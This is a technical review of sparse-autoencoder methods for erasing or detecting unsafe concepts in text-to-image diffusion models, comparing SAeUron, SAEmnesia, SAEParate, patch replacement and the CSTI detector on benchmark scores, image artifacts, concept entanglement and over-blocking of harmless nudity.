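SAeUron misses about a fifth of its targets and does little damage to other content, according to the published scores. In the recomputed scores, it removes more of its targets, but the classifier no longer recognises the style that should have been kept in about a quarter of images. The team that recomputed the scores has a competing method, which is a reason to rerun the benchmark before relying on either set. Until someone does, the recomputed retention scores are safer to plan around because they are lower, and they better match how the edited images look.

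### Activations outside the normal range

The encoder in SAeUron's SAE sets negative scores to zero, so a feature's strength normally can't be negative. An edit that sets a strength to −20 therefore builds an activation from a combination of feature strengths that the SAE never uses to describe a real activation. The image model's later layers learned to process activations that occur in normal use. Their training doesn't determine how they process one far outside that range, called an out-of-distribution activation.

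Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how much the edits change the activations at the edited layer. They generated an image of each UnlearnCanvas object with and without the edit and compared the activations. They tested four kinds of SAE: SAeUron; their own SAEmnesia; G-SAE, a design for language models that also learns from labels; and the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo. For the last two, the edit subtracts a multiple of a feature direction from the original activation.

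The first two columns below show how much of the edited data fell outside the original distribution at the median multiplier. "Length" is the square root of the sum of an activation's squared values. The last column gives the share of edited images with visible artifacts, as measured by a test described later.

| SAE | Single numbers out of range | Lengths out of range | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
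| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Unedited activations mostly have a length of around 100, while some edited ones reach 1,000. An edit can become large because the shifts from many features add up. In the worked example, one feature moved the activation by 22. Twenty shifts of that size in perpendicular directions would total about 98, roughly the length of the original activation. If the directions partly aligned, the total would be larger.

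The normal range comes from only one image per object, so some of the values counted as outside it may be ordinary ones that the sample missed. That can't explain lengths ten times greater than usual, though. The comparison with SAeUron is also uncertain, because the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for its edit leaves out the reconstruction error, which Cywiński and Deja add back. If the code left it out too, imperfect reconstruction would account for part of the shift. But the edits to G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE involve no reconstruction and changed the lengths even more, so the size of the push is the better explanation.

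### What the damage looks like

Cassano and colleagues counted spoiled images using Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to mark an image as bad if it had a large patch that broke from the surrounding style, contained little except one flat colour, or showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. It marked 2% of 1,020 images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as bad. With SAeUron's edit, the share was 57%.

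The rate depends heavily on the concept. It was 98% for birds, 88% for cats and 75% for bears, but 31% for humans, whom the edit hardly removes. Cassano and colleagues show that weak multipliers leave a horse in the picture, while strong ones replace it with blotches.

The standard scores don't show this. Unlearning accuracy counts a grey patch where a bird should be as a success, and FID on everyday captions barely changes when a single subject is damaged.

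Cassano and colleagues checked the automatic judge, Qwen2-VL, against people because it can be wrong, particularly about pictures in abstract styles. They had 18 annotators judge 150 images, some from unmodified Stable Diffusion, some edited with SAEmnesia, and some made with a gentler method they propose as a replacement. By majority vote, the annotators found artifacts in none of the unmodified images and in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's. Qwen2-VL found them in 10.0% and 39.5% of the same images, respectively. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

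Qwen2-VL thus flagged some undamaged images but missed more than half of the damage that people saw. The annotators didn't judge SAeUron's images, so its 57% comes only from Qwen2-VL. If Qwen2-VL undercounts damage as much there, people would find artifacts in even more of the images.

These rates are for objects, and Cassano and colleagues did not measure artifacts for style erasure. The objection is probably weaker for styles, because SAeUron erases a style by reversing one feature with a multiplier of only −1. With a mean of 0.5, that would turn a strength of 2 into −1, a far smaller change than for objects.

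### Limiting the size of the edit

If the problem is that the push is too big, one remedy is to cap it. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, do this in SDXL. They train a single SAE for four blocks and all 50 denoising steps, so that one feature keeps the same meaning wherever it appears. For each concept they take the ten best features in each block by SAeUron's score, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. The edit then subtracts their directions from the block's output $h$:

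$$h' = h - \lambda\,\sigma \sum_i g_i\, w_i\, z_i\, f_i.$$

The weight $g_i$ falls from 1 for the best feature to 0.1 for the tenth. The weight $w_i$ varies over the denoising steps and averages 1, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to the block's scale. For nudity, $\lambda$ is 5. When both weights are 1, the edit subtracts five times what the feature contributes, so a strength of 2 becomes −8, compared with −20 in the SAeUron example. Lei and Yao then cap the average relative change to the activations at 0.2 per step, which can shrink the edit further.

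The edit removed nearly all detectable nudity. On 142 nudity prompts from I2P, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 59 images from unmodified SDXL and in one after the edit, where it detected feet. UCE left 37 such images, and the best of the other methods compared left 16. On 139 prompts whose original images had all triggered the detector, the edit again left one flagged image. These are counts of images, so they can't be compared with SAeUron's count of 18 body parts.

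Capping the size of an edit doesn't guarantee a normal activation, because even a small change in an unusual direction can push the activation outside the range that later layers can handle. NudeNet can't distinguish a ruined picture from a successful edit, since it finds no nudity in either. A developer who adopts a capped edit should still measure its artifact rate, preferably with human judges.

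### Using features only to find the concept

Cassano and colleagues go further and stop editing features altogether. In their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), the SAE only locates the concept. PER then overwrites the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image:

1. At each denoising step, the SAE encodes all 256 positions. PER marks a position if any of the concept's chosen features is stronger there than its mean $\mu_i(D)$, the same test that SAeUron uses.
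2. PER also marks every position within a margin around the detected ones. The usual margin is one position.
3. For each marked position, PER picks an unmarked position at random and copies its activation across.
4. If it has marked the entire image, PER fills it with random noise instead.

Suppose a dog covers a square of 4 × 4 positions. PER marks those 16 positions and the 20 surrounding them, including diagonals. It then fills all 36 with copied activations, for example from grass and sky, and the remaining denoising steps blend them into a background. The model itself produced every copied activation, so their values are within the normal range. PER also needs no multiplier, which avoids a search over six to nine strengths for each concept.

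With a margin of one, PER produced fewer artifacts than the multiplier for all four SAEs:

| SAE | Artifacts, multiplier | Artifacts, PER | UA, multiplier | UA, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

For SAeUron, the rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. Images of objects meant to be kept also improved, with FID falling from 50.56 to 34.88.

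The 18 annotators found artifacts in 10.0% of PER's images, compared with 90.7% for SAEmnesia's multiplier. In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images, each with one image from either method, and chose PER 95.5% of the time when they had a preference. About a fifth of all judgments were ties in which they rated both images as bad, so PER fails on some images too.

The UA of 14% in the SDXL Turbo row means that the classifier still found the object in most images, so PER made the pictures cleaner without removing much from them. The choice of block may explain this, since Cassano and colleagues used up.0.1, which mainly controls colour and texture. In Baker's tests on the composition block of the same model, with retrained classifiers, SAeUron's edit reached a UA of 93.7%.

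### What the margin costs

PER depends on marking enough of the image. The next table shows its scores on SAeUron's features with different margins, next to the multiplier edit:

| Edit | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| PER, no margin | 49.1% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| PER, margin of 1 | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| PER, margin of 2 | 88.8% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

Without a margin, about half of the target objects still appear in the images. Cassano and colleagues explain that information about an object spreads to neighbouring positions, which the features don't mark. Timing probably contributes too, because replacement without a margin was concentrated in the later steps, when object positions are largely fixed. They measured the share of positions replaced at each step using SAEmnesia's features.

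The margin brings UA back up but lowers IRA by 14 points, to below its level with the multiplier. False alarms do more damage under PER than under the multiplier. If a chosen feature responds weakly to part of another animal, the multiplier makes only a small change, while PER discards the whole activation and its neighbours. More precise features reduce this damage. With G-SAE and a margin of one, PER kept its IRA at 96.1% and reached an average score of 95.3%, the best of any SAE method Cassano and colleagues tested and slightly above SalUn's 94.3%.

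They also tried other ways to fill the gap, using SAEmnesia's features. Copying the nearest unmarked position instead of a random one lowered UA from 77.8% to 59.5%, presumably because the nearest positions still carry traces of the object. Filling the gap with random noise gave an average score of 89.9%, compared with 91.0% for random copies. The benchmark's scores therefore barely distinguish a plausible background from noise, which is another reason to measure artifacts directly.

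Copied activations are not entirely normal either. Cassano and colleagues found that the copied values closely match those of the image as a whole. But activations also carry information about their location, as Surkov and colleagues showed with probes in SDXL Turbo. If the same is true of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an activation copied from the top left to the centre still carries information about the top left, and the model would not itself produce a patchwork of such copies. This could explain some of the remaining artifacts.

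PER brought little or no improvement for some concepts. The artifact rate stayed at 31.4% for humans and fell only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, a difference of two images if the edited set also had 51 images per object. Cassano and colleagues attribute such variation to how well the SAE detects each concept. If the features for humans respond in the wrong places, PER will overwrite the wrong parts of the picture regardless of the replacement method.

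Results for nudity were mixed. With SAeUron's features, PER left 21 detections on I2P, compared with 18 for the multiplier, and detections of female breasts rose from four to nine. With a single SAEmnesia feature, PER reduced the total from 47 to 27. Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 98% of the images edited for nudity with SAEmnesia's multiplier, compared with 39.7% for PER. Some of the low nudity counts in this field may therefore come from images so degraded that there is little left to detect.

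## Entangled concepts: when blocking one thing damages another

Reversing a feature and overwriting the positions where it is active both assume that the feature belongs to the forbidden concept alone. Often it doesn't. Two concepts are entangled when they depend on the same features, so that changing one changes the other. A filter can face three different problems here:

- One feature serves several concepts. A fur feature is active on dogs and on cats, so removing it damages both.
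- One concept is spread over many features, which researchers call feature splitting. Removing a few of them leaves the others to draw the concept.
- The harm lies in a combination. A child and a cigarette are each ordinary subjects, and removing the features for either one spoils many harmless pictures.

Suppose dogs activate a fur feature at strength 3 and a snout feature at 2, while cats activate fur at 3 and whiskers at 2. Removing the fur feature takes away 60% of the activity for both animals. Removing the snout feature doesn't affect cats, but it leaves 60% of the activity for dogs, which may be enough to draw something that still looks like a dog.

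SAeUron's score doesn't always choose the snout, because it depends on the comparison images. Suppose each kind of object has 5 units of activity in total:

| Dogs compared with | Fur score | Snout score |
|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.40 |
| 19 kinds of object, of which only cats have fur | 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57 | 0.40 |

With 19 kinds of object, the cats almost disappear in the average, and the shared feature ranks first.

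### Why training leaves concepts entangled

The SAE's loss compares an activation with its reconstruction. No term in it refers to dogs or cats, so the loss does not specifically reward learning separate features for each.

Sharing a feature between concepts can even lower the SAE's loss. The SAE processes one image position at a time, and a patch on a dog's back may look much like a patch on a cat's. Suppose an SAE has room for four features. If it learns fur, snout, whiskers and grass, it can rebuild dogs, cats and lawns. If it splits fur into dog fur and cat fur, it rebuilds the animals equally well but has no feature left for grass.

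The same loss also encourages splitting one concept into several features. If fur is common in the training images and varies a lot, separate features for short fur, curly fur and fur in shadow rebuild it more accurately than one feature can. A larger SAE has more room for separate dog and cat features, but training may produce more fur features instead.

The concept of nudity can be split across many features. According to Cassano and colleagues, SAeUron edits the 205 highest-scoring features, which leaves 18 detections on I2P.

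### Cats, dogs and rabbits

Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron has trouble when the concept to erase closely resembles one to keep. They also publish the classifier's accuracy on every object after the erasure of each of the 20. These are some of the worst cases, in percent:

| Erased | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Frogs | Fishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 97.8 | 99.6 |
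| Dogs | 4.2 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Rabbits | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 51.0 | 12.6 |
| Fishes | 99.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| Frogs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 |

Erasing cats also removes dogs and rabbits almost completely. This is easy to miss in the average accuracy on the 19 objects other than cats, which is still about 87.5%. Dogs and rabbits are both entangled with cats, but much less with each other. Erasing rabbits doesn't affect dogs, and erasing dogs leaves most rabbits recognisable. The damage isn't always predictable from the concepts' names. For example, a filter for fish also removes rabbits.

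Cywiński and Deja traced part of the interference between cats and dogs to feature 17704, which is active on the heads of both animals. Their score selects it for both during the first ten of 100 denoising steps. In later steps, the features selected for one animal are inactive or much weaker on the other. Blocking the shared feature in those first ten steps may be enough to damage the other animal, because objects take shape early.

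Methods that don't use SAEs also damage other concepts when they block one. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats concepts as a network, where the strength of each link is how much erasing one concept affects another. Erasing a concept had a strong effect only on concepts close to it. Testing randomly chosen concepts will therefore miss most of the damage, so developers should test the closest concepts first.

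Damage also builds up as a filter blocks more concepts. When another team used SAeUron to erase architecture, bears, birds, butterflies and cats together, the method removed all five targets but also nearly everything else, and the average of IRA and CRA fell to 5%.

### SAEmnesia: one feature for each concept

Cassano and colleagues designed SAEmnesia mainly to prevent splitting. They start with an ordinary trained SAE and assign each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas to the feature with the highest SAeUron score for it. They then continue training with labels taken from the prompts, so every activation from a prompt about a bear counts as "bear". The new loss is

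$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,L_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda\,L_1.$$

The concept assignment term $L_{\text{CA}}$ is the average of $-\log \sigma(v_c)$ over the concepts present, where $v_c$ is the score of the assigned feature before TopK and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for a concept is 0.69 at a score of 0 and only 0.02 at a score of 4, so training raises the bear feature's score when a bear is present. The decorrelation term $L_{\text{DC}}$ penalises object features that rise and fall together with style features. $L_1$ penalises feature activity in general.

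The balance between the terms matters. Cassano and colleagues used $\beta = 3$, and at $\beta = 10$ the model produced completely white images.

After this training, one feature carries much more of each concept. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040. A developer then only has to choose a multiplier. Trying seven multipliers takes seven tests per concept, compared with 210 if the developer also tries every number of features from 1 to 30. The multipliers are also smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 instead of −21.25.

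SAEmnesia does less to stop objects from sharing features, because its concept assignment term raises the dog feature on dogs but doesn't lower it on cats, and its decorrelation term compares objects only with styles. Cats and dogs therefore still shared their most active feature at ten steps, the same number as in SAeUron. Three experimental variants eliminated this overlap, but they averaged between 69% and 86% on erasing objects, compared with 91.5% for the main version. Cassano and colleagues list interference between similar concepts as a remaining limitation, and suggest penalising correlation most strongly between the most similar pairs.

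Nudity didn't fit into one feature. Editing the assigned feature left 47 detections on I2P, more than SAeUron's 18. Editing two features left nine but used a multiplier of −600, which is a concern because strong edits cause artifacts. Cassano and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little nudity, since only two of the prompts asked for it.

### SAEParate: pushing concepts apart

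*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAEParate, which trains a sparse autoencoder to use different features for different concepts, while still letting each concept use several.

During training, the SAE encodes all positions of an image at one denoising step. SAEParate averages the feature strengths over the image, giving more weight to positions where the model's cross-attention links the image to the concept's word. A dog then counts for more than the lawn behind it. Scaling the average to length 1 gives a vector $u_i$ for each example $i$, and the contrastive loss compares these vectors:

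$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, $P(i)$ is the set of other examples with the same label, and $\tau = 0.07$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is low when examples of the same concept have similar vectors and examples of different concepts do not. $P(i)$ always contains at least one example, taken from a neighbouring denoising step.

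In the toy example, the strengths of the fur, snout and whiskers features are (3, 2, 0) for the dog and (3, 0, 2) for the cat, which gives a cosine similarity of 9/13, or 0.69. Feature strengths can't be negative here, so the similarity reaches 0 only if the animals have no active features in common. The contrastive loss therefore pushes the SAE towards learning separate features for dog fur and cat fur, which the ordinary loss doesn't reward.

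This makes the reconstruction worse. In a comparison on an eighth of the training prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained rose from 17.2% to 21.7%. The average similarity between different concepts fell from 0.73 to 0.06.

Kim, Jung and colleagues also added a layer to the encoder, because a single layer was too simple to separate the concepts. Both changes were needed for the highest accuracy. On the same reduced data, unlearning accuracy for objects was 58.1% with the ordinary SAE, 83.8% with only the contrastive loss, 47.6% with only the extra layer and 95.6% with both. Averaging over all positions without the attention weights lowered accuracy to 79.4%.

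Trained on all the prompts, SAEParate removes objects about as well as SAEmnesia:

| Object erasure | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, published scores | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAeUron, recomputed by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

SAEParate's retention scores aren't directly comparable with SAEmnesia's. When Kim, Jung and colleagues retrained SAeUron from its public code, they got scores close to the published ones, so they probably also used the scoring procedure that Cassano and colleagues consider inconsistent. The fair comparison for SAEParate is with the first row, against which it gains 16 points of unlearning accuracy and loses about one point of CRA. Against the recomputed scores, SAEmnesia improves on SAeUron in all three columns.

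SAEParate's advantage is larger when several concepts are erased. Erasing the same five objects that reduced SAeUron's retention to 5% left SAEParate's at 88%. However, SAEParate was less thorough, removing between 67% and 98% of each target.

SAEParate also did better than SAeUron when the concepts were very similar. Kim, Jung and colleagues tried to erase golden retrievers while keeping 13 other dog breeds. SAEParate removed all the retrievers and kept 77.2% of the other breeds, while SAeUron removed 75.0% and kept 33.1%. Even though it was trained for this purpose, SAEParate lost nearly a quarter of the other dogs.

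A first test on a transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, was less encouraging. SAEParate had higher unlearning accuracy than SAeUron (71.7% vs. 43.3%) but lower retention (60.3% vs. 70.8%). These figures are rough because the classifiers used to measure them were trained on another model's images.

### Erasing naked men but keeping naked women

Kim, Jung and colleagues also tried to separate two kinds of nudity. They trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 5,000 everyday captions and a few prompts containing "naked man" or "naked woman". They then erased one at a time and counted NudeNet's detections of exposed breasts and genitalia on the sexual prompts in I2P:

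| Model | Erased | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Nothing | 340 | 14 |
| SAeUron | Naked woman | 253 | 19 |
| SAeUron | Naked man | 242 | 15 |
| SAEParate | Naked woman | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate | Naked man | 266 | 0 |

SAeUron hardly separated male from female nudity. Its edit for "naked man" removed 98 female detections and no male ones. SAEParate did much better. Kim, Jung and colleagues report that it reached 100% unlearning accuracy and 78.2% retention for "naked man".

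The unmodified model produced only 14 male detections, so the 100% figure rests on very little evidence. The same edit removed 74 female detections, about five times as many as the male detections it targeted. Erasing "naked woman" is a better test of removal because it starts from 340 detections. SAEParate left 89 of them, or 26%.

Few developers will want to block only one of these two concepts, but the experiment shows that training can partly separate concepts that share skin, poses and settings. It didn't test whether training can also separate nudity from harmless pictures of bodies, which a filter must do.

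### What the labels cost

An ordinary SAE needs no labels during training. SAEmnesia needs labels for the concepts in each training image. SAEParate needs only labels that show which images belong together, and these can be coarse. In the dog test, the only labels were "forget" for golden retrievers and "retain" for all the other breeds.

Both methods take their labels from prompts, which is easy but risky for sensitive content. If a neutral prompt produces a nude image, as "japanese body" often did, its activations won't be labeled "nudity". A developer could run a detector on the finished training images and label them by what they show, although the labels would include the detector's mistakes.

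The training also takes more computation. Each SAEmnesia training step takes 385 milliseconds instead of 71. SAEParate's object SAE took 46 hours to train on an Nvidia B200 GPU, while SAeUron's took 28 hours on a much slower GPU.

The more serious cost is that someone has to list the concepts before training. SAeUron depends on its training data too. Its unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for the styles it trained on but much lower for the 25 left out, and both repairs have been through the same test:

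| Unseen styles | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.0% | 67.4% | 98.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 53.1% | 69.9% | 98.3% |
| SAEParate | 72.6% | 68.5% | 98.4% |

SAEParate removes unseen styles more often, but all three methods damage almost a third of the other unseen styles. Shared features may explain this damage. If the SAE has no feature for a new style, it has to represent that style with features learned from other styles, and several new styles may use the same ones. The high CRA shows that the objects in the pictures are preserved, so the damage is again concentrated among the target's neighbours.

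When a new kind of harmful content appears, a developer can retrain or use the existing feature that fits best. Cassano and colleagues recommend retraining for the strongest match and using an existing feature when practicality matters more. They also doubt that assigning one feature to each concept would scale from their 70 concepts to 20,000 or more, because so many assignments are harder to keep stable and separate.

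### When the harm is in the combination

Separating concepts doesn't help when each concept is harmless and only their combination is harmful. Suppose an SAE has clean features for "child" and "cigarette". Editing the first removes children from every picture, and editing the second removes every cigarette, including those in scenes with adults. The filter needs a rule that applies only when both concepts are present.

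SAeUron's edit can't apply such a rule because it tests each feature on its own and treats each image position separately, and the child's face and the cigarette may be at different positions. A developer could add a rule that edits the cigarette features only if the child features are active anywhere in the image, but it would work only if both were detected reliably.

UnlearnCanvas includes a harmless version of this problem. The target is an object in a style, such as dogs in cartoon style, and the model should still draw dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. For this task, Kim, Jung and colleagues trained SAEParate with a label for each combination. They gave extra weight to pairs of images that share only the object or only the style, since these are the easiest to confuse. The scores are averages over 50 combinations:

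| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

SAeUron mostly erases the style, and the adapted SAEmnesia mostly erases the object. Only SAEParate removes the combination and keeps both parts.

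Its retention may be somewhat lower than the figure in the table. In a separate test of edit strengths, none of the 18 settings kept more than 88.0% of other objects in the same style. In an SAE trained on less data, rewording the prompts, for instance with synonyms for the objects, lowered removal from 86.2% to 81.3% but hardly changed retention.

Harmful combinations are probably harder to block than combinations of a style and an object. A style covers the whole image, so one activation on the dog can represent both "dog" and "cartoon". But a child and a cigarette are separate objects, and whether the image is harmful may depend on how they relate to each other. SAEParate also had a label for each target combination before training and drew at least a fifth of every batch from those combinations, but nobody can list every harmful combination in advance.

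Some methods that don't use SAEs address combinations of concepts directly. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes one called CoGFD, which uses language-model agents to build a graph of concepts related to the target, then trains the image model away from the target while preserving the related concepts. This changes the model's weights, so each new target needs more training.

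Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) work on the text embedding instead, in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They study two failures on prompts that name several things. A filter for "mammal" may miss "poodle", and a filter for "car" may produce a blue dog from the prompt "a blue car next to a dog", because it removes the car but not its colour.

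The HGSS method looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category, so it can identify a poodle as a mammal, for example. It also checks whole phrases, so that "baseball bat" doesn't count as an animal. During the early denoising steps, it adjusts the embedding to keep each attribute with its own noun. On a benchmark for such side effects, the rate at which subcategories escaped erasure was 10.02, compared with 29.54 for the method HGSS builds on, and attribute leakage fell by roughly half.

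Violence and hate have no ready-made list of types like the list of mammals in a word database. A raised arm can be part of an assault or a tennis match, and a hateful symbol can appear in a history lesson. SAeUron's edit had almost no effect on violence in the I2P test. No one seems to have published a test of an SAE edit on harmful combinations of ordinary things.

### Bodies that aren't pornography

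Nudity overlaps with a lot of harmless content. Pictures of skin diseases, marble statues and families on a beach all show bare skin, and some share poses with pornography. If the SAE represents these harmless images with the same features as pornography, a filter for nudity will change them too, which is called over-blocking.

A method can improve its score on the usual nudity test by removing harmless content, and one that dressed everyone from neck to toe would get an excellent score. Cywiński and Deja counted 743 detections for the unmodified model, including 148 armpits, 170 bellies and 63 feet. These three categories make up 51% of the total, and all of them are normal to see on a beach. SAeUron reduced these 381 detections to ten.

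SAeUron's good FID on everyday captions is weak evidence that it preserves medical pictures or classical nudes, which are rare among everyday photographs. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often SAE edits spoil medical, artistic or beach images.

Measurements of other methods suggest that the problem could be large. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a model to erase nudity can stop it from drawing people at all. Models retrained with three methods failed to produce a proper person from the prompt "A person". They divide the concepts that appear alongside a target into harmful ones, such as "naked", and benign ones, such as "person", and argue that existing tests overlook the benign ones.

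The CARE score measures how well a model can still generate a benign concept after another concept has been erased. The model generates images from prompts that contain the benign concept, and CLIP compares each image with the word for that concept and with 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of images for which the concept's word is the closest match. Its correlation with counts by human raters was 0.905 across targets and methods.

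The score would also work for an SAE filter, but "person" is an easy concept to keep. An edit that puts clothes on a patient and hides the rash would still score well, because the image still shows a person. A harder test would use words such as "statue", "swimmer" and "eczema", and have people check whether each edited image still serves its purpose.

Protecting benign concepts during training also has limits. Kim, Lee and colleagues build a list of words to preserve by collecting words that match images of the target concept, then dropping those closest to it in meaning. Their example of a word to drop is "body", which is too close to nudity. This makes sense for blocking pornography, but it leaves anatomy unprotected.

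Ordinary image classifiers also have trouble separating artistic nudity from pornography. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three of them on artistic nudes, all of which counted as safe. The classifiers flagged 21.5% to 47.9% of contemporary works that had been censored online, and 7.4% to 35.8% of nudes from WikiArt, a collection of paintings. The classifier with the fewest false alarms was simply more permissive, since it also missed 28% of the pornographic images.

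Prompt filters can be even blunter. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) audited image generators and found that every model blocked any prompt containing "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. For "a person giving birth", only DALL-E 3 produced images, and both were wrong. These results describe services in 2024 and don't predict an SAE's error rate. An SAE edit could do better because it can respond to what is in the picture, but only if its features distinguish a nude sculpture from a naked person.

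*OVERT* (2025) provides prompts that could be used for part of this test. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. It measures how often a service refuses, but a model with an SAE edit always returns an image, which the edit may have altered without notice. A developer would therefore have to generate each image with and without the edit, from the same starting noise, and ask people whether the edited one still shows what the prompt describes. Running the unsafe prompts at the same edit strength would show how much unsafe content the edit blocks for that amount of damage.

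## Using features to detect unsafe content during generation

A filter can also read the features without changing them. If the features for a forbidden concept become active while the image is forming, the service stops the job and shows the user nothing. An accepted image is what the unmodified model would have produced, so it has none of the artifacts that strong edits cause. A mistake has a different consequence, though, because the service refuses a harmless request when there is a false alarm.

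Patch replacement already uses features as detectors, but it applies them separately at each position. To stop generation, the developer needs one decision for the whole image, computed from the feature strengths at 256 positions. Averaging the strengths favours large objects, so the maximum works better for something as small as a cigarette. A whole-image decision also works well for rules about combinations, such as a child with a cigarette.

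### What can be read at each step

Cywiński and Deja used a recognition test to check their chosen features, and it also gives an idea of how early features become useful. At each of 100 denoising steps, the label was based on the five saved examples with the most similar feature strengths. Random guessing among the 20 objects would be right 5% of the time.

The two best features for each object gave high accuracy at most steps. With all the SAE's features, accuracy rose as the image took shape. For styles, one chosen feature per style did about as well as the full set, but accuracy began to rise only around timestep 30. The plots count timesteps down from 100 to 1, so this could be as late as 70 steps into the process. A detector for an artist's style might therefore not be accurate until most of the computation is done.

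The test is easier than a filter's real task because every example showed one of 20 known objects, and the classifier only had to choose among them. A filter has to find a few unsafe images among everything else people ask for.

An image's content can be determined long before it would be visible in a preview. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) demonstrated this in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* by giving Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood, then switching after one step to a prompt about a dog on the grass. The finished image still contained blood. A filter that reads only the final prompt would miss the blood, but the model's activations might reveal it.

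### Detectors that don't use an SAE

Several teams have built detectors that read the generator's internal signals directly. The most thoroughly tested comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. Their method, CSTI (conditional semantic trajectory interception), uses the two passes that guidance already runs at each step. It subtracts the activations of the unprompted pass from those of the prompted pass:

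$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}.$$

Both passes start from the same half-formed image, so the difference shows how the prompt changes the network's response. The detector then works as follows:

1. It records $D_t$ in one middle layer at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50.
2. For each number in the activation, it computes the mean over all image positions and the root mean square, which measures size regardless of sign. A number that is 2 at half the positions and −2 at the others has a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 2. With 1,280 numbers per activation, the three steps give 7,680 values.
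3. It compresses these values to 128, and a linear classifier turns them into a risk score.
4. It compares the score with the scores of 200 harmless prompts, and stops the job if no more than 14 of them scored at least as high.

Each generator and each concept needs its own detector, but training one takes only 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples. None of these examples are prompts written to get past a filter.

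Li and colleagues tested CSTI on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts. Many of the prompts were written to get past filters. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The table shows the time per request and the share of unsafe prompts caught, with equal weight given to nudity and violence.

| Generator | CSTI | Best other detector inside the generator | Best prompt filter tested | Full image | Stopped at step 15 |
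|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 40.3% | 2.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 87.1% | 40.3% | 2.4 s | 0.7 s |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 42.0% | 6.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 77.6% | 42.8% | 21.2 s | 8.2 s |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 41.2% | 62.4 s | 23.5 s |

Stopping at step 15 saved between 61% and 72% of the generation time on intercepted requests. The method works on both U-Nets and transformers, but less well on some kinds of prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it caught only 78.4% of one collection of attack prompts.

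A detector using only step 5 caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violence prompts. Waiting longer mainly reduces false alarms. When Li and colleagues set the threshold using the 200 harmless prompts, the detector that combined all three steps wrongly flagged 4.2% of other harmless prompts, compared with 10.4% for step 15 alone and 15.9% for step 5 alone.

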